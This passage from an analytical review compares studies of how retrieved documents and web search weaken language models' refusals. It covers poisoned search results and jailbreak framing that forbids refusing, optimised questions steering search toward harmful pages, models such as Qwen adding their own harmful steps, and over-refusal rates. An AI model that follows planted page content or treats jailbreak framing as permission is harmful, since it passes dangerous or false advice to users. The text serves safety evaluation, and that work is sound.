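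The experiment had no comparison with harmless passages, so some of the 67.12% might have occurred with any documents, though the Wikipedia results for this model suggest that share is small. BehnamGhader and colleagues also did not isolate the effect of a single matching answer. NV-Embed ranked a passage from the right answer first for 59.04% of requests and in the top five for 78.46%, and most of the other passages it returned came from answers to different harmful requests. A model given ten passages therefore often received many harmful instructions, only some of which matched the question.

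BehnamGhader and colleagues tested six retrievers, two of which were built from language models with safety training. Those two ranked a harmful passage first for more than 99% of the harmful requests, so safety training for generating text evidently carried over poorly to ranking it. The retrievers that did best on harmless questions generally did best on harmful ones too, so a better retriever would make harmful documents easier to retrieve.

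### The same question under four conditions

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) removed the retriever and chose the documents for each question in advance. This makes it possible to compare how one model answers the same question with different kinds of document, which the Wikipedia study's design did not allow.

They began with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as explosives, fraud, hate speech and self-harm. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, looked for usable harmful information in each article and wrote questions that the article could answer. The main experiment used 346 questions from 20 categories, with at most 20 in each. Five open models answered every question in four conditions, which made 6,920 responses:

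- no documents, with an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge;
- one answer-bearing article;
- articles on the same topic that did not contain the answer, almost always three;
- randomly chosen articles on harmless subjects such as gardening and rivers, usually three.

The last three conditions instructed the model to answer only from the documents. A second language model checked the first two kinds of article. It found that none of the on-topic sets answered the question, but rated 42.2% of the answer-bearing articles as only partial answers.

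Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured accuracy and harm separately. For accuracy, a third model compared each response with a summary of the harmful answer and marked whether the response conveyed at least one specific item or method from it. Two people checked 100 of these marks, and one agreed with 95% of them and the other with 96%. The table below gives accuracy on the harmful questions and, in the last column, on harmless questions from another benchmark, MIRAGE.

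| Model | No documents | Answer-bearing | On-topic | Random | Harmless questions, answer-bearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% | 90.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% | 87.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% | 84.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% | 91.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% | 82.4% |

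Llama-3.1-8B gave the harmful answer to about 22 questions with no documents, 143 with the article containing the answer, 15 with related articles and one with random articles. All five models were by far the most accurate with the article containing the answer and least accurate with random articles. They could also read documents well enough to answer most harmless questions, as the last column shows, so the explanation for Gemma-7B does not apply to them.

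The answer-bearing condition had one article and the on-topic condition usually had three, so the two differ in the amount of text as well as the presence of an answer. Article lengths could also be very uneven. In the one example that Indira Saravanan and Fraser print in full, the three on-topic articles total 33,864 characters and the three random ones total 8,261, including one of only 32 characters. This variation seems unlikely to explain the increases of 30 to 67 points in the answer-bearing condition, but it matters for the smaller differences between the other conditions.

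### Ability and willingness

An answer-bearing document makes a model more able to answer, and it may also make the model more willing. Accuracy mixes the two. If w is the share of questions that a model tries to answer and a is the share of those attempts that are correct, then

accuracy = w × a

On the harmless questions from MIRAGE, which a model has no reason to refuse, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 4.5% without documents to 87.8% with the right document. Almost all of that increase must come from the model being better able to answer. The rise from 6.4% to 41.3% on harmful questions could in principle have the same cause. Suppose the model tried to answer 64% of the harmful questions without documents and got 10% of its attempts right, and that with the article it tried 49% and got 85% of those right. Accuracy would rise by about the reported amount even though the model had become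 less willing to answer.

These numbers are invented, and the model probably did not behave this way. Judged harm also rose sharply in the answer-bearing condition for every model, and a refusal would not normally be judged harmful. But judged harm does not measure willingness alone either, because a vague or mistaken attempt is less likely to look dangerous than a detailed one. To measure willingness directly, a researcher would have to count all attempts, including failed ones.

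The last column of the table allows a rough estimate of how much the models held back once they had the answer. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 used the document correctly about 90% of the time for harmless questions and 41% for harmful ones, which suggests that their safety training still blocked around half of the answers. Qwen scored almost the same on both kinds of question, and Ministral scored higher on the harmful ones, which suggests that safety training had very little effect on either model once the article was in the prompt. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because partial answers to harmful questions received credit and many of the articles contained only part of the answer.

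Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave five models documents containing the answers to harmless and harmful questions. Models that were more accurate on the harmless questions tended to be less accurate on the harmful ones, with a correlation of −0.70. They had expected a positive correlation, because a model that extracts information well should extract harmful information well too. They suggest that larger and more capable models may also have better safeguards.

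Five points are too few to support this. A standard 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.70 with five observations runs from about −0.98 to +0.48, so the true relationship could be strongly negative, absent or moderately positive. Leaving out Phi-4 weakens the correlation to −0.50. The models also came from five different developers and differed little in reading ability, from 82.4% to 91.9%. The data do show that models with similar reading ability can differ greatly in how often they pass on harmful information. Poor reading can make a model look safe, as it did with Gemma-7B, but among models that read well, other differences seem to matter more.

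### Judged harm

Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted a response as unsafe if at least two of three safety judges (Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) flagged it. For all five models, the rate of unsafe responses was highest in the answer-bearing condition and lowest in the random condition. With on-topic articles, the rates for Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about the same as without documents, or lower. Phi-4's rate was slightly higher than without documents but very low. Only Qwen gave clearly more unsafe responses with on-topic articles than with none, though far fewer than with an answer-bearing article.

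Judged harm was generally lower than accuracy, so some responses gave the harmful answer without being flagged. Indira Saravanan and Fraser read a selection of responses and found two common types. Some gave historical accounts or described non-violent crimes, which they thought the judges should often have flagged. Others gave the information but said it was for educational purposes only. Measuring only judged harm would miss these responses, while measuring only accuracy would count a plain historical fact the same as a working method.

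Qwen's results suggest that judged harm can also rise without a similar rise in accuracy. Its accuracy was almost the same with on-topic articles as with no documents, at 17.3% and 15.9%, while its judged harm rose noticeably. When asked about dispersing a chemical agent, Qwen refused without documents. With on-topic articles, it acknowledged that they did not contain the answer and then listed steps of its own. Such a list can be harmful without matching the reference answer. It is also an example of the elaboration that the attack studies could not detect, because Qwen had been instructed to use only the articles and added steps that were not in them. Nobody reports whether the steps were correct.

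Adding documents that contained the answer increased harmful responses most on technical subjects, such as explosives, drugs, cyberattacks and chemical and radiological weapons. This fits the idea that documents mainly make models more able to answer, because models are less likely to know such details already. Ministral and Qwen also gave more harmful responses to questions about suicide and self-harm, where a lack of technical knowledge is less of an obstacle.

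A model's safety without documents only partly predicted its safety with them. An and colleagues had concluded that the safest models without retrieval tend to be the safest with it. Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B fit this pattern, ranking safest and second safest of the five models both with and without documents. Qwen was third safest without documents but the least safe when given articles that contained the answer or were on topic.

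### Why the studies disagree about harmless documents

An and colleagues found that safe documents raised Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe responses by more than seven percentage points, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser found no such increase for its close successor, Llama-3.1-8B. Both teams told the models to answer only from the documents, but their experiments differed in other ways.

| | An and colleagues | Indira Saravanan and Fraser |
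|---|---|---|
| Models | Eleven, open and commercial | Five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters |
| Harmful questions | 5,592 | 346, written from Wikipedia articles |
| Documents | Top five passages from BM25 | Up to three chosen articles, each cut at 12,000 characters |
| Harmless documents | Retrieved sets labelled safe | On-topic articles checked for answers, and random articles |
| Judge | Llama Guard 2 | Majority of three judges |
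| Effect of harmless documents | Unsafe responses rose | Clear rise only for Qwen-2.5-7B |

Indira Saravanan and Fraser used fewer questions, but they would still have seen a 7.6-point increase in Llama-3.1-8B if it had been there. Such an increase would be about 26 extra unsafe responses out of 346, more than five times the standard error for a model that starts near zero. Their sample is too small to show whether weaker effects, such as Phi-4's slight rise, are real.

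Part of the disagreement may come from different standards for what counts as a harmless document. Indira Saravanan and Fraser kept a question only if the on-topic articles contained none of the answer, and counted articles with a partial answer as containing it. Some of the sets that An and colleagues counted as safe may have included partial answers, but such sets would have to be very common to explain the whole result. Llama-3-8B gave about 418 unsafe responses when given sets labelled safe. If overlooked harmful sets led to unsafe responses 31.5% of the time, as the sets recognised as harmful did, it would take more than 1,300 of them to produce that many, which is a quarter of all the sets labelled safe.

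The documents may also have differed in how closely they matched the question. BM25 chose the top five from millions of short passages, so those passages were probably very close to the question's topic. The on-topic articles could be less closely related. For a question about making an incendiary device, they were general articles on non-lethal weapons, a rocket launcher and a mortar. A passage that almost answers the question might lead a model to fill in the missing part, whereas a general article might only show that the answer is absent. Neither team tested this by varying the closeness of harmless documents in small steps.

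The choice of judge could also matter, since Llama Guard 2 may be more likely than the newer study's three-judge majority to flag a neutral summary of a dangerous subject. However, its successor, Llama Guard 3, flagged 14.1% of all responses in that study, fewer than the 17.4% flagged by the majority. Running the three newer judges on the older responses would show how much the choice of judge contributed.

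The remaining difference is the models, and in each study models responded differently to the same documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-8B responded very differently to the same Wikipedia passages, as did Qwen and Gemma to the same on-topic articles. The most reasonable conclusion is that harmless documents on a dangerous subject make some models less safe, but that this is not a general property of retrieval. Any explanation based on the prompt's length, its topic or a mismatch with safety training must also explain why models differ. The evidence is more consistent for documents that contain the answer, which raised harm in every model that either Indira Saravanan and Fraser or BehnamGhader and colleagues tested.

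### Refusing on principle and lacking the answer

Many studies count any refusal as a safe result, but a model using retrieval may decline either because the request is harmful or because it can't find the answer in the documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had a language model sort 4,065 refusals by reason. Refusals for lack of information generally became more common with on-topic articles, and even more common with random ones.

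One question asked how a particular extremist text proposed to cause fatal car accidents. Without documents, Phi-4 declined to discuss harmful activities and suggested that a worried user contact the authorities. When given gardening articles, it apologised and said the documents did not mention the text. A safety judge would pass both replies. But the second reply does not show that Phi-4 would withhold the answer if the documents contained it, and an attacker could remove the stated reason for refusing by planting a document that does.

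The random condition is a weak test of safety training because the instruction to use only the documents gives the model grounds to decline any question they don't answer, harmful or not. Llama-3.1-8B's 0.3% accuracy in that condition may mostly result from following this instruction. The answer-bearing condition is more informative because it removes those grounds, at least for the articles that contain a full answer. Comparing the random condition with and without the instruction would show how much of the apparent safety came from the instruction.

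The sorting was less reliable than the marking of accuracy. Two people checked 100 refusals and agreed with the model on 84% and 85% of them. Almost all their disagreements were about replies that opened with an apology for lacking information but then answered anyway, which the two people did not count as refusals. The same pattern made Qwen's response about the chemical agent harmful, so an automatic count of refusals could record some of the worst responses as safe.

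The same ambiguity affects evidence that harmful documents can instead make models refuse more. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) paired harmful and harmless questions with sets of three, five or seven passages containing different mixtures of harmful and harmless text. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions. Sets with only harmless passages had little effect, while a single harmful passage between two harmless ones doubled the refusal rate. Refusals were most common for questions about chemistry, followed by medicine and law. Qwen1.5-7B, an older Qwen model, refused only 4.7% of the harmless questions.

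A harmful document could plausibly lead a model to answer or to refuse, depending on the user's question. The model may use the document as source material when it answers the user's harmful question, but may refuse when the question is innocent and the text is out of place. Refusals by some models would limit an attacker who wants to put harmful content into the answer to an everyday question, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues did in *Poisoned LangChain*.

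But the 53.4% probably overstates how often the models refused for safety reasons. Maskey and colleagues told the models to answer only from the passages. When every passage was harmful, the passages were unlikely to contain the answer to a harmless question, and a model following the instruction would have had to say so. Their judge sorted responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, with no category for a lack of information. Some of the refusals that they attribute to harmful text may therefore have been accurate reports that the passages lacked the answer.

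### How much the safety judges disagree

Most of these rates depend on an automatic judge, and judges differ. Researchers usually measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of responses on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned unsafe labels at random at its usual rate. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a κ of 0.66 between Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the other two pairs.

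The correction for chance agreement is large because most responses are safe. Llama Guard 3 flagged 14.1% of the responses and WildGuard 19.6%, so they would agree on about 72% by chance. A κ of 0.66 means they agreed on about 90%. After the same correction, the 85% agreement between judges that An and colleagues reported could be moderate or poor, depending on how many responses the judges flagged. It would give a κ of 0.53 if both judges flagged 20% of responses, but only 0.17 if both flagged 10%.

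In the newer study, the strictest judge also varied with the topic of the question. ShieldGemma flagged only 0.2% of responses to questions about fraud, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 14.8% and WildGuard 16.2%. For chemical weapons, ShieldGemma flagged the most, at 33.0%, compared with 15.8% for Llama Guard 3 and 19.0% for WildGuard. The results differ partly because ShieldGemma applies four policies, on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material, and fraud fits none of them well. A study made up mostly of fraud questions could therefore find retrieval nearly harmless with one judge and quite harmful with another. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser averaged over all categories, the judges gave different rates but ranked the four conditions similarly, so the ranking is more reliable than any single percentage.

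Averaging scores across judges does not remove an error that is more common in one condition than another. A judge rarely labels a short refusal as harmful, but it might mislabel a neutral summary of an article about explosives. Models write more summaries when they are given documents, so with such a judge the measured rate of harmful answers would rise with retrieval even if none of the answers were dangerous. Two judges can agree because both make the same mistake, so people would have to read a sample of answers from each condition to estimate this error.

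A judge can also change its verdict if it sees the retrieved documents. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, used the same kind of Wikipedia retrieval as An and colleagues and collected 54,179 responses to harmful questions from eight models. Five judges, including Llama Guard 2, labelled every response twice, once with only the question and once with the question and the retrieved documents. The response itself stayed the same. The share of changed verdicts, which She and colleagues call the flip rate, is

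FR = (number of responses whose label changed) / (number of responses)

It averaged 8.4% and reached about 15% for one judge. One document was enough to cause most of the changes. She and her colleagues read 150 of the changed verdicts and found that 64% had gone from correct to wrong. When the judges labelled questions instead of responses, harmless documents tended to push them towards "safe", whether or not the question was harmful.

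An average flip rate of 8.4% is about as large as the entire rise that An and colleagues found for Llama-3-8B. The flips partly cancel out, so the overall rate would change by less than 8.4%. If the push towards "safe" applies to responses too, a judge that sees the documents would tend to undercount harmful responses rather than overcount them. But the size of the change varied with the judge and with the model that wrote the response. An experimenter who changes the documents and also shows them to the judge can't tell how much of the difference came from the model rather than the judge.

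## Refusals and harmful answers when models search the web

In the controlled tests, the experimenter or a fixed retriever chose the documents. A search agent is a model that writes its own search queries, reads the results and composes an answer, so it partly determines what it reads. If it turns a harmful request into a search, it may find the answer on a page that nobody planted. It can also link to a harmful page without repeating the content, or pass on false or dangerous advice in response to an innocent question. Studies of web search have measured all of these failures, but only answers to harmful requests are direct evidence that retrieval weakens refusal.

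### Refusal rates with and without search

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, gave harmful requests to five models, first without retrieval and then as agents that could search. One agent searched Wikipedia. Two others searched the web through DuckDuckGo, using different agent software (Agno and AutoGen). Four of the five were small open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the fifth was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

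They also tested a public "uncensored" version of each open model, without retrieval. The makers of these versions had removed the model's refusal direction, a direction in its internal activations whose strength correlates with refusal and partly controls it.

The requests were 200 unsafe prompts from the XSTest test set and 250 harmful tasks from SafeArena, a test set for agents that operate websites. A model called Prometheus judged the responses. On samples of 50, its agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) was 0.79 for refusals and 0.75 for harmfulness. The table gives the refusal rates.

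| Test set and model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web (Agno) | Web (AutoGen) | Uncensored, no retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest: Qwen2.5-3B | 96% | 68% | 55% | 82% | 6% |
| XSTest: Llama-3.2-3B | 98% | 86% | 88% | 88% | 79% |
| XSTest: Gemma-3-4B | 98% | 79% | 78% | 83% | 75% |
| XSTest: Mistral-7B | 95% | 81% | 79% | 78% | 47% |
| XSTest: GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 85% | 89% | 85% | not tested |
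| SafeArena: Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 62% | 67% | 72% | 10% |
| SafeArena: Llama-3.2-3B | 82% | 65% | 62% | 61% | 58% |
| SafeArena: Gemma-3-4B | 88% | 63% | 61% | 57% | 24% |
| SafeArena: Mistral-7B | 86% | 57% | 57% | 47% | 46% |
| SafeArena: GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 68% | 57% | 63% | not tested |

Every model refused less often with retrieval, whichever agent and test set Yu and colleagues used. On XSTest, the average refusal rate fell from 97% to 80% with Wikipedia, and was 78% and 83% with the two web agents. On SafeArena, it fell from 84% to 63% with Wikipedia, and was 61% and 60% with the web agents. Nearly all of the drop occurred with Wikipedia, so these figures hardly support the researchers' description of safety as declining further when access widens to the open web.

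The agent software sometimes mattered more than the source. With the same search engine and the same prompts, Qwen refused 55% of the XSTest requests under Agno and 82% under AutoGen.

The reported margins of error are wider than samples of 200 and 250 would give. For Qwen with Wikipedia on SafeArena, the margin is 12 percentage points, about what 60 responses would give; 250 would give 6 points. Some runs may therefore have covered only part of the test set. Most of the drops are still too large to be sampling error, but differences of a few points between agents mean little.

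Yu and colleagues also tested four sizes of Gemma 3 with Wikipedia. On XSTest, retrieval lowered the refusal rate by 31 points for the 1-billion-parameter model, 21 for the 4-billion, 12 for the 12-billion and 6 for the 27-billion. On SafeArena, the rate fell by 58 points for the smallest model and 21 for the largest. Yu and colleagues stress that the drop persists at every size, but it was much smaller in the larger models. Four models from one family can't establish how a much larger model would behave, but they suggest that the results for 3-billion-parameter models overstate the problem for bigger ones.

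### What the agents wrote when they did not refuse

A model that answers a request it would previously have refused does not necessarily give a harmful answer. Yu and colleagues had Prometheus score safety separately, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). For XSTest, they defined a score of 4 as an appropriate response, free of harmful content, that might lack sensitivity. All the agents averaged above 4. The Qwen web agent that refused only 55% of requests scored 4.14, while uncensored Qwen scored 2.92. Many of the agent's extra answers must therefore have been fairly harmless, although the average could be above 4 even if a few were very bad.

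SafeArena gives more cause for concern. Its agents averaged between 3.25 and 4.29, compared with 4.16 to 4.82 for the same models without retrieval. A drop to 4 doesn't necessarily mean harm, because a response that declines without giving an ethical reason scores 4, as does an irrelevant one. But an average below 4 requires some responses to score 3 or less, which means they at least hint at a harmful solution. Three of the five models (Qwen, Gemma and Mistral) averaged below 4 with at least one of the agents, so some of the refusals lost with retrieval were replaced by help with a harmful task.

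One of Yu and colleagues' examples is hard to classify. A user asked how to carve a scar into their own arm. Llama refused without search. With search, it found pages about scarification, a form of body art, and summarised the practice and its history, with advice to see a doctor and find a qualified artist. Yu and colleagues present the answer as a safety failure. It arguably is one, since the user might be at risk of self-harm and received no support. But because the search returned pages about body art, the answer was more about an established practice than about how to injure oneself.

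There was no such decline on harmless requests. On 250 safe prompts from XSTest, the Llama web agent scored 4.45 and the model without retrieval scored 4.39, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Comparison with uncensored models

According to Yu and colleagues, agents built on safety-trained models often behave more unsafely than uncensored models without retrieval. Their refusal rates allow a direct check. Let r_0 be the refusal rate of a safety-trained model without retrieval, r_a the rate of the same model as an agent, and r_u the rate of its uncensored version. Then

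s = (r_0 − r_a) / (r_0 − r_u)

is the agent's loss of refusals as a share of the loss caused by uncensoring. A value of 0 means that retrieval made no difference, and 1 means that the agent refused as rarely as the uncensored model. The claim needs values above 1.

For the Qwen web agent with the lowest rate on XSTest, s is (96 − 55) / (96 − 6), or 0.46. The four open models, three agents and two harm test sets give 24 such values, ranging from 0.16 to 0.98. The value closest to 1 is for the Mistral AutoGen agent on SafeArena, which refused 47% of requests, compared with 46% for uncensored Mistral.

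A high value of s does not necessarily mean that an agent has become compliant. Removing the refusal direction worked unevenly, and uncensored Llama still refused 79% of the XSTest prompts. The three Llama agents' refusal rates on XSTest fell by only 10 to 12 percentage points, yet s is above 0.5 for all of them.

The safety scores offer little more support. In 22 of the 24 comparisons, the agent scored higher than the uncensored model. The exceptions are the two Mistral web agents on SafeArena, which scored 3.25 and 3.32 against the uncensored model's 3.34. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.3.

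The claim fits better with the social bias tests that Yu and colleagues ran alongside the harm tests, where agents refused less often than the uncensored model in 14 of 24 comparisons. But those tests ask questions such as whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries, and refusing is not clearly the right response. A model that answers by looking up employment figures and reporting them isn't doing anything very dangerous. Uncensoring also changed little on some of these questions. Mistral refused 95% of one set before uncensoring and 93% after, so an agent could refuse less often than the uncensored version and still refuse most of the time.

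A smaller experiment does support the claim for harmful requests. Yu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B a retriever that ranks Wikipedia passages by similarity of meaning, as many company systems do. With the retriever, the model refused 68% of the XSTest prompts, against 78% for uncensored Llama, and 36% of the SafeArena tasks, against 54%. The values of s are about 1.5 and 1.6. Its safety scores were slightly higher than the uncensored model's on XSTest (4.59 against 4.41) and slightly lower on SafeArena (3.54 against 3.61), so it did not clearly do more harm. The experiment tested only one small model, but its set-up is the closest of all these experiments to ordinary RAG.

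### Whether it matters what the agent retrieves

Yu and colleagues also conclude that the loss of safety is largely independent of the retrieved material. They tested this with three Wikipedia agents built on Llama-3.2-3B. The first made one query and read one document. The second made up to four rounds of queries and retrieved ten documents in each. The third did the same, but with queries that a program had tuned to find relevant pages. On HoVer, a set of factual claims to be checked against Wikipedia, the first agent found 26.7% of the needed pages, the second 16.8% and the third 49.7%.

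In this experiment, refusals fell noticeably with a single document, and reading more documents lowered them only a little further. The agent with better search queries was often slightly safer than the one with ordinary queries.

This does not show that the documents' content is irrelevant, because Yu and colleagues never controlled what the documents said. Finding the right pages for fact-checking is also a different task from finding answers to harmful requests, so a more accurate agent may not have read more dangerous pages. All three agents wrote their own queries, so most of their documents were probably on the topic of the request.

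Indira Saravanan and Fraser did control the content, and random documents produced the safest answers in their study. Both results could hold if one on-topic document is enough to lower refusals and an irrelevant one is not. A search agent would rarely retrieve only irrelevant documents, since it searches for pages that match the request. But random documents may also have looked so safe because the models were instructed to use only the documents. Without that instruction, agents might have fallen back on what they already knew.

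The single-document result is also hard to interpret because Yu and colleagues gave the model new instructions and a search tool along with the document when they made it an agent. They suggest that instructions to retrieve and answer may take priority over safety. An experimenter could separate the causes by keeping the agent's instructions and tools the same and replacing its search results with random pages, or with none. Refusals would recover if the original pages were responsible, and stay low if the agent's set-up was.

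### Search tools that find harmful passages on request

What an agent reads also depends on whether its search tool retrieves harmful text when asked. BehnamGhader and colleagues tested six retrievers on this, without a model that writes answers. For 61.35% of 520 malicious requests, LLM2Vec, the best performer, ranked a passage from the matching harmful answer first. DPR, an older and weaker retriever, did so for only 15.96%, but it ranked a harmful passage of any kind first for 43.08%.

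BehnamGhader and colleagues' corpus made the task fairly easy, because every harmful passage in it answered one of these requests. The passages were also written by a language model, and the researchers acknowledge that retrievers may favour such text. On the open web, a harmful answer would compete with news stories, warnings and court reports on the same subject.

A second experiment tested how precisely a user could choose among similar passages. For each of 50 requests, the researchers had a model write ten different passages and, for each passage, a detailed query describing what set it apart. They gave the queries to Promptriever, a retriever trained to follow instructions. The described passage had an average rank of 2.09 on a scale from 0 (the closest match) to 100 (the most distant). A user with access to such a corpus could therefore ask for the version of a harmful method that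 suits their circumstances. Safety training in the answering model would not prevent this, because the user needs only the list of search results.

The 67.12% rate of harmful responses that BehnamGhader and colleagues reported for Llama-3-8B reflects jailbreak framing as well as harmful passages. Their prompt forbade the model to refuse, ruled out words common in refusals and described the request as fictional. Poisoned LangChain's rates also reflected both framing and passages. The passages probably contributed to the 67.12% rate, because all three models gave more harmful responses with passages than without them. But the framing may explain much of the difference between that rate and the 31.5% that An and colleagues found for the same model when unaltered Wikipedia passages contained a harmful answer.

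### Harmful answers and harmful links

Commercial search models usually list their sources, and a source can be harmful even if the answer is not. In *When Search Goes Wrong*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted harmful answers and harmful sources separately. They tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and two of Google's Gemini Flash, all with built-in web search.

The CREST-Search method uses a language model trained to write harmless-looking questions that lead the search towards harmful pages. It produced 1,500 questions across five categories: harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Each question was run three times, and two automatic classifiers checked both the answer and the linked pages. The overall failure rate was 80.5%.

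Ou and colleagues report that 89.3% of the failures involved a harmful link and that 74.7% involved a harmful link with a harmless answer. Subtraction gives the remaining figures, and multiplying by 80.5% converts them to shares of all questions.

| Outcome | Share of failures | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful link, harmless answer | 74.7% | 60.1% |
| Harmful link and harmful answer | 14.6% | 11.8% |
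| Harmful answer only | 10.7% | 8.6% |
| All failures | 100% | 80.5% |

The model gave harmful answers to about 20% of the questions. For most of the rest, it wrote something harmless but linked to a page that a classifier flagged. The page can still hurt someone who follows the link, and users may take a link from a chatbot as a recommendation. But a conventional search engine could return the same page, and the model did not write anything it was trained to refuse.

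Several features of the design raise the 80.5% figure. A flag from either classifier counted as a failure, and the violence category includes depictions of death and severe injury, so an ordinary news report might qualify. Ou and colleagues also optimised the questions. When a question did not produce a failure, another model suggested revisions, for up to ten rounds. In the harassment category, this raised the rate from 34.6% after one round to 73.8% after ten. When a general-purpose model wrote the questions without special training or examples, the overall rate was only 31.1%. The 80.5% figure therefore reflects persistent testing and should not be read as the rate ordinary users would encounter.

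The study also provides little evidence about whether search weakens refusal. Ou and colleagues wanted questions that the models would not refuse, and they didn't ask the same questions with search turned off. The models might have given some of the harmful answers without search.

Ou and colleagues also ran four existing prompt sets or methods for provoking harmful answers on the same commercial models. Classifiers judged between 49.9% and 87.9% of those prompts toxic, compared with 23.6% of CREST-Search's questions. The older prompts produced a harmful answer or a harmful link in only 5.2% to 11.6% of cases. Ou and colleagues treat these low rates as a weakness of the older methods, some of which may have been out of date. The rates also suggest that commercial models with live search usually avoided harmful output when a request was openly harmful. Without a test of the same prompts with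 search off, we can't tell whether search made harmful output slightly more likely.

### One bad page among the search results

An innocent question can get a dangerous answer if one of the search results is unreliable. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful output, prompt injection and misinformation. For each case, a language model wrote one unreliable web page, which the system added after the top five real Google results. Another model checked the answer for a specific bad consequence, such as a false claim about a medicine, and people agreed with its verdicts more than 95% of the time.

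They tested 17 models. In the simplest setup, the system searched for the user's exact question and gave the model the results. With tool calling, the model wrote its own search queries and could search up to three times. A deep-research system divided the question into parts and searched in several rounds. The table shows how often the unreliable page led to the bad consequence for GPT-4.1-mini, the most vulnerable model in the simplest setup.

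| Risk | Simple search | Tool calling | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 87.9% | 75.6% | 60.6% |
| Prompt injection | 88.9% | 79.4% | 9.4% |
| Misinformation | 96.7% | 90.6% | 77.2% |
| All five risks | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |

In the simple set-up, attacks succeeded between 18.4% and 90.5% of the time overall, depending on the model, and models that reason before answering generally did better. Averaged over all 17 models, misinformation attacks succeeded 72.9% of the time, harmful output attacks 58.8% and prompt injection 55.3%. The safest combination that Dong and colleagues single out was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tool calling, at 4.6%.

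The harmful-output rates measure how often a model repeats dangerous advice from the planted page, not how well its safety training withstands a harmful request. The questions in that category include how to make a garden pesticide from household chemicals and how to build a water steriliser at home. A model has no reason to refuse these, so a harmful answer isn't evidence of jailbreaking. Poisoned LangChain raises concerns about this kind of failure. The category also overlaps with misinformation, because a pesticide recipe may be dangerous simply because it is wrong.

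Dong and colleagues kept a case only if a small model, Qwen3-8B, produced the bad consequence with the planted page but not without it. The page therefore clearly caused the failures, at least for that model. Pandora and Poisoned LangChain lacked this comparison.

The same filter makes the success rates hard to generalise. Dong and colleagues drafted 867 harmful-output cases to obtain 60 usable ones (6.9%), but needed only 318 drafts for misinformation. If none of the rejected harmful-output drafts would have worked on GPT-4.1-mini, the attack's success rate on that model over all 867 drafts would be about 6% instead of 87.9%. The true figure is probably higher, since some drafts that failed on Qwen would have worked on another model. Dong and colleagues say that their rates measure susceptibility in a simulation, not how often deployed systems fail.

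Reading more sources seems to help. With a limit of nine searches, GPT-4.1-mini failed in 74.33% of cases when it could stop early and in 36.67% when it had to use all nine. But the planted page appeared only in the first search, so every later search returned only real results. If an attacker had pages on several related topics, they could appear in later searches too, and the extra reading would offer less protection.

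### Evidence from deployed products

Yu and colleagues tested one finished product, Operator, OpenAI's agent for carrying out tasks in a web browser. It refused 79% of the XSTest prompts and had a safety score of 4.56, compared with 97% and 4.95 for a model without tools. They do not name the model without tools, so it may not be the one Operator ran on, and a difference in training could explain some of the gap. Operator also had a wide range of tools, and the comparison does not separate the effect of retrieved pages from that of the other tools.

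The same experiment included an agent with search, code execution, file management and email. The agent refused 85% of the prompts, but its safety score was 4.91, almost identical to the baseline's, so again a lower refusal rate may not mean much more harm.

Dong and colleagues describe a developer who lost about $2,500 after using code that ChatGPT gave him. The code came from an unreliable GitHub page in ChatGPT's search results, and using it exposed his private key. The case shows that bad search results can hurt users of a real product, but it did not involve bypassing a refusal, because writing code is an ordinary service.

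They also measured how often unreliable pages turn up without an attack. They generated 1,000 queries that users might type and collected 8,933 top results from Google. GPT-4.1 judged 4.3% of these to be content farms, sites that publish shallow articles to attract search traffic. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with and without search, and 46 of its answers changed. In most of those cases, search made the model more willing to accept a risky treatment. The changes are few, and some might have occurred if the model had answered twice without searching, but the shift toward riskier answers is worrying because nobody had planted any pages.

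Dong and colleagues report that OpenAI had people probe its deep-research system by hand before release, and they criticise such testing as hard for outsiders to examine or repeat. Their own method has to intercept the search tool, so they could not apply it to finished commercial agents. Instead, they connected commercial models to their own search system.

The newest models in these web-search studies, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are from 2025. Dong and colleagues tested both, but only with innocent questions. The clearest measurements of a drop in refusals come from GPT-4o-mini and open models small enough to run on a single graphics card.

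## Whether models trust sources more than users

One explanation for these failures is that models trust retrieved documents too much, and perhaps more than they trust the user. Trust here means how much a model's output changes when a statement appears to come from a particular source. In experiments from 2026, several models gave up correct answers much more readily when a source contradicted them than when a user did. But the questions were trivia and exam problems, and this kind of trust can't by itself explain why a model answers a harmful request.

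### Belief, obedience and permission

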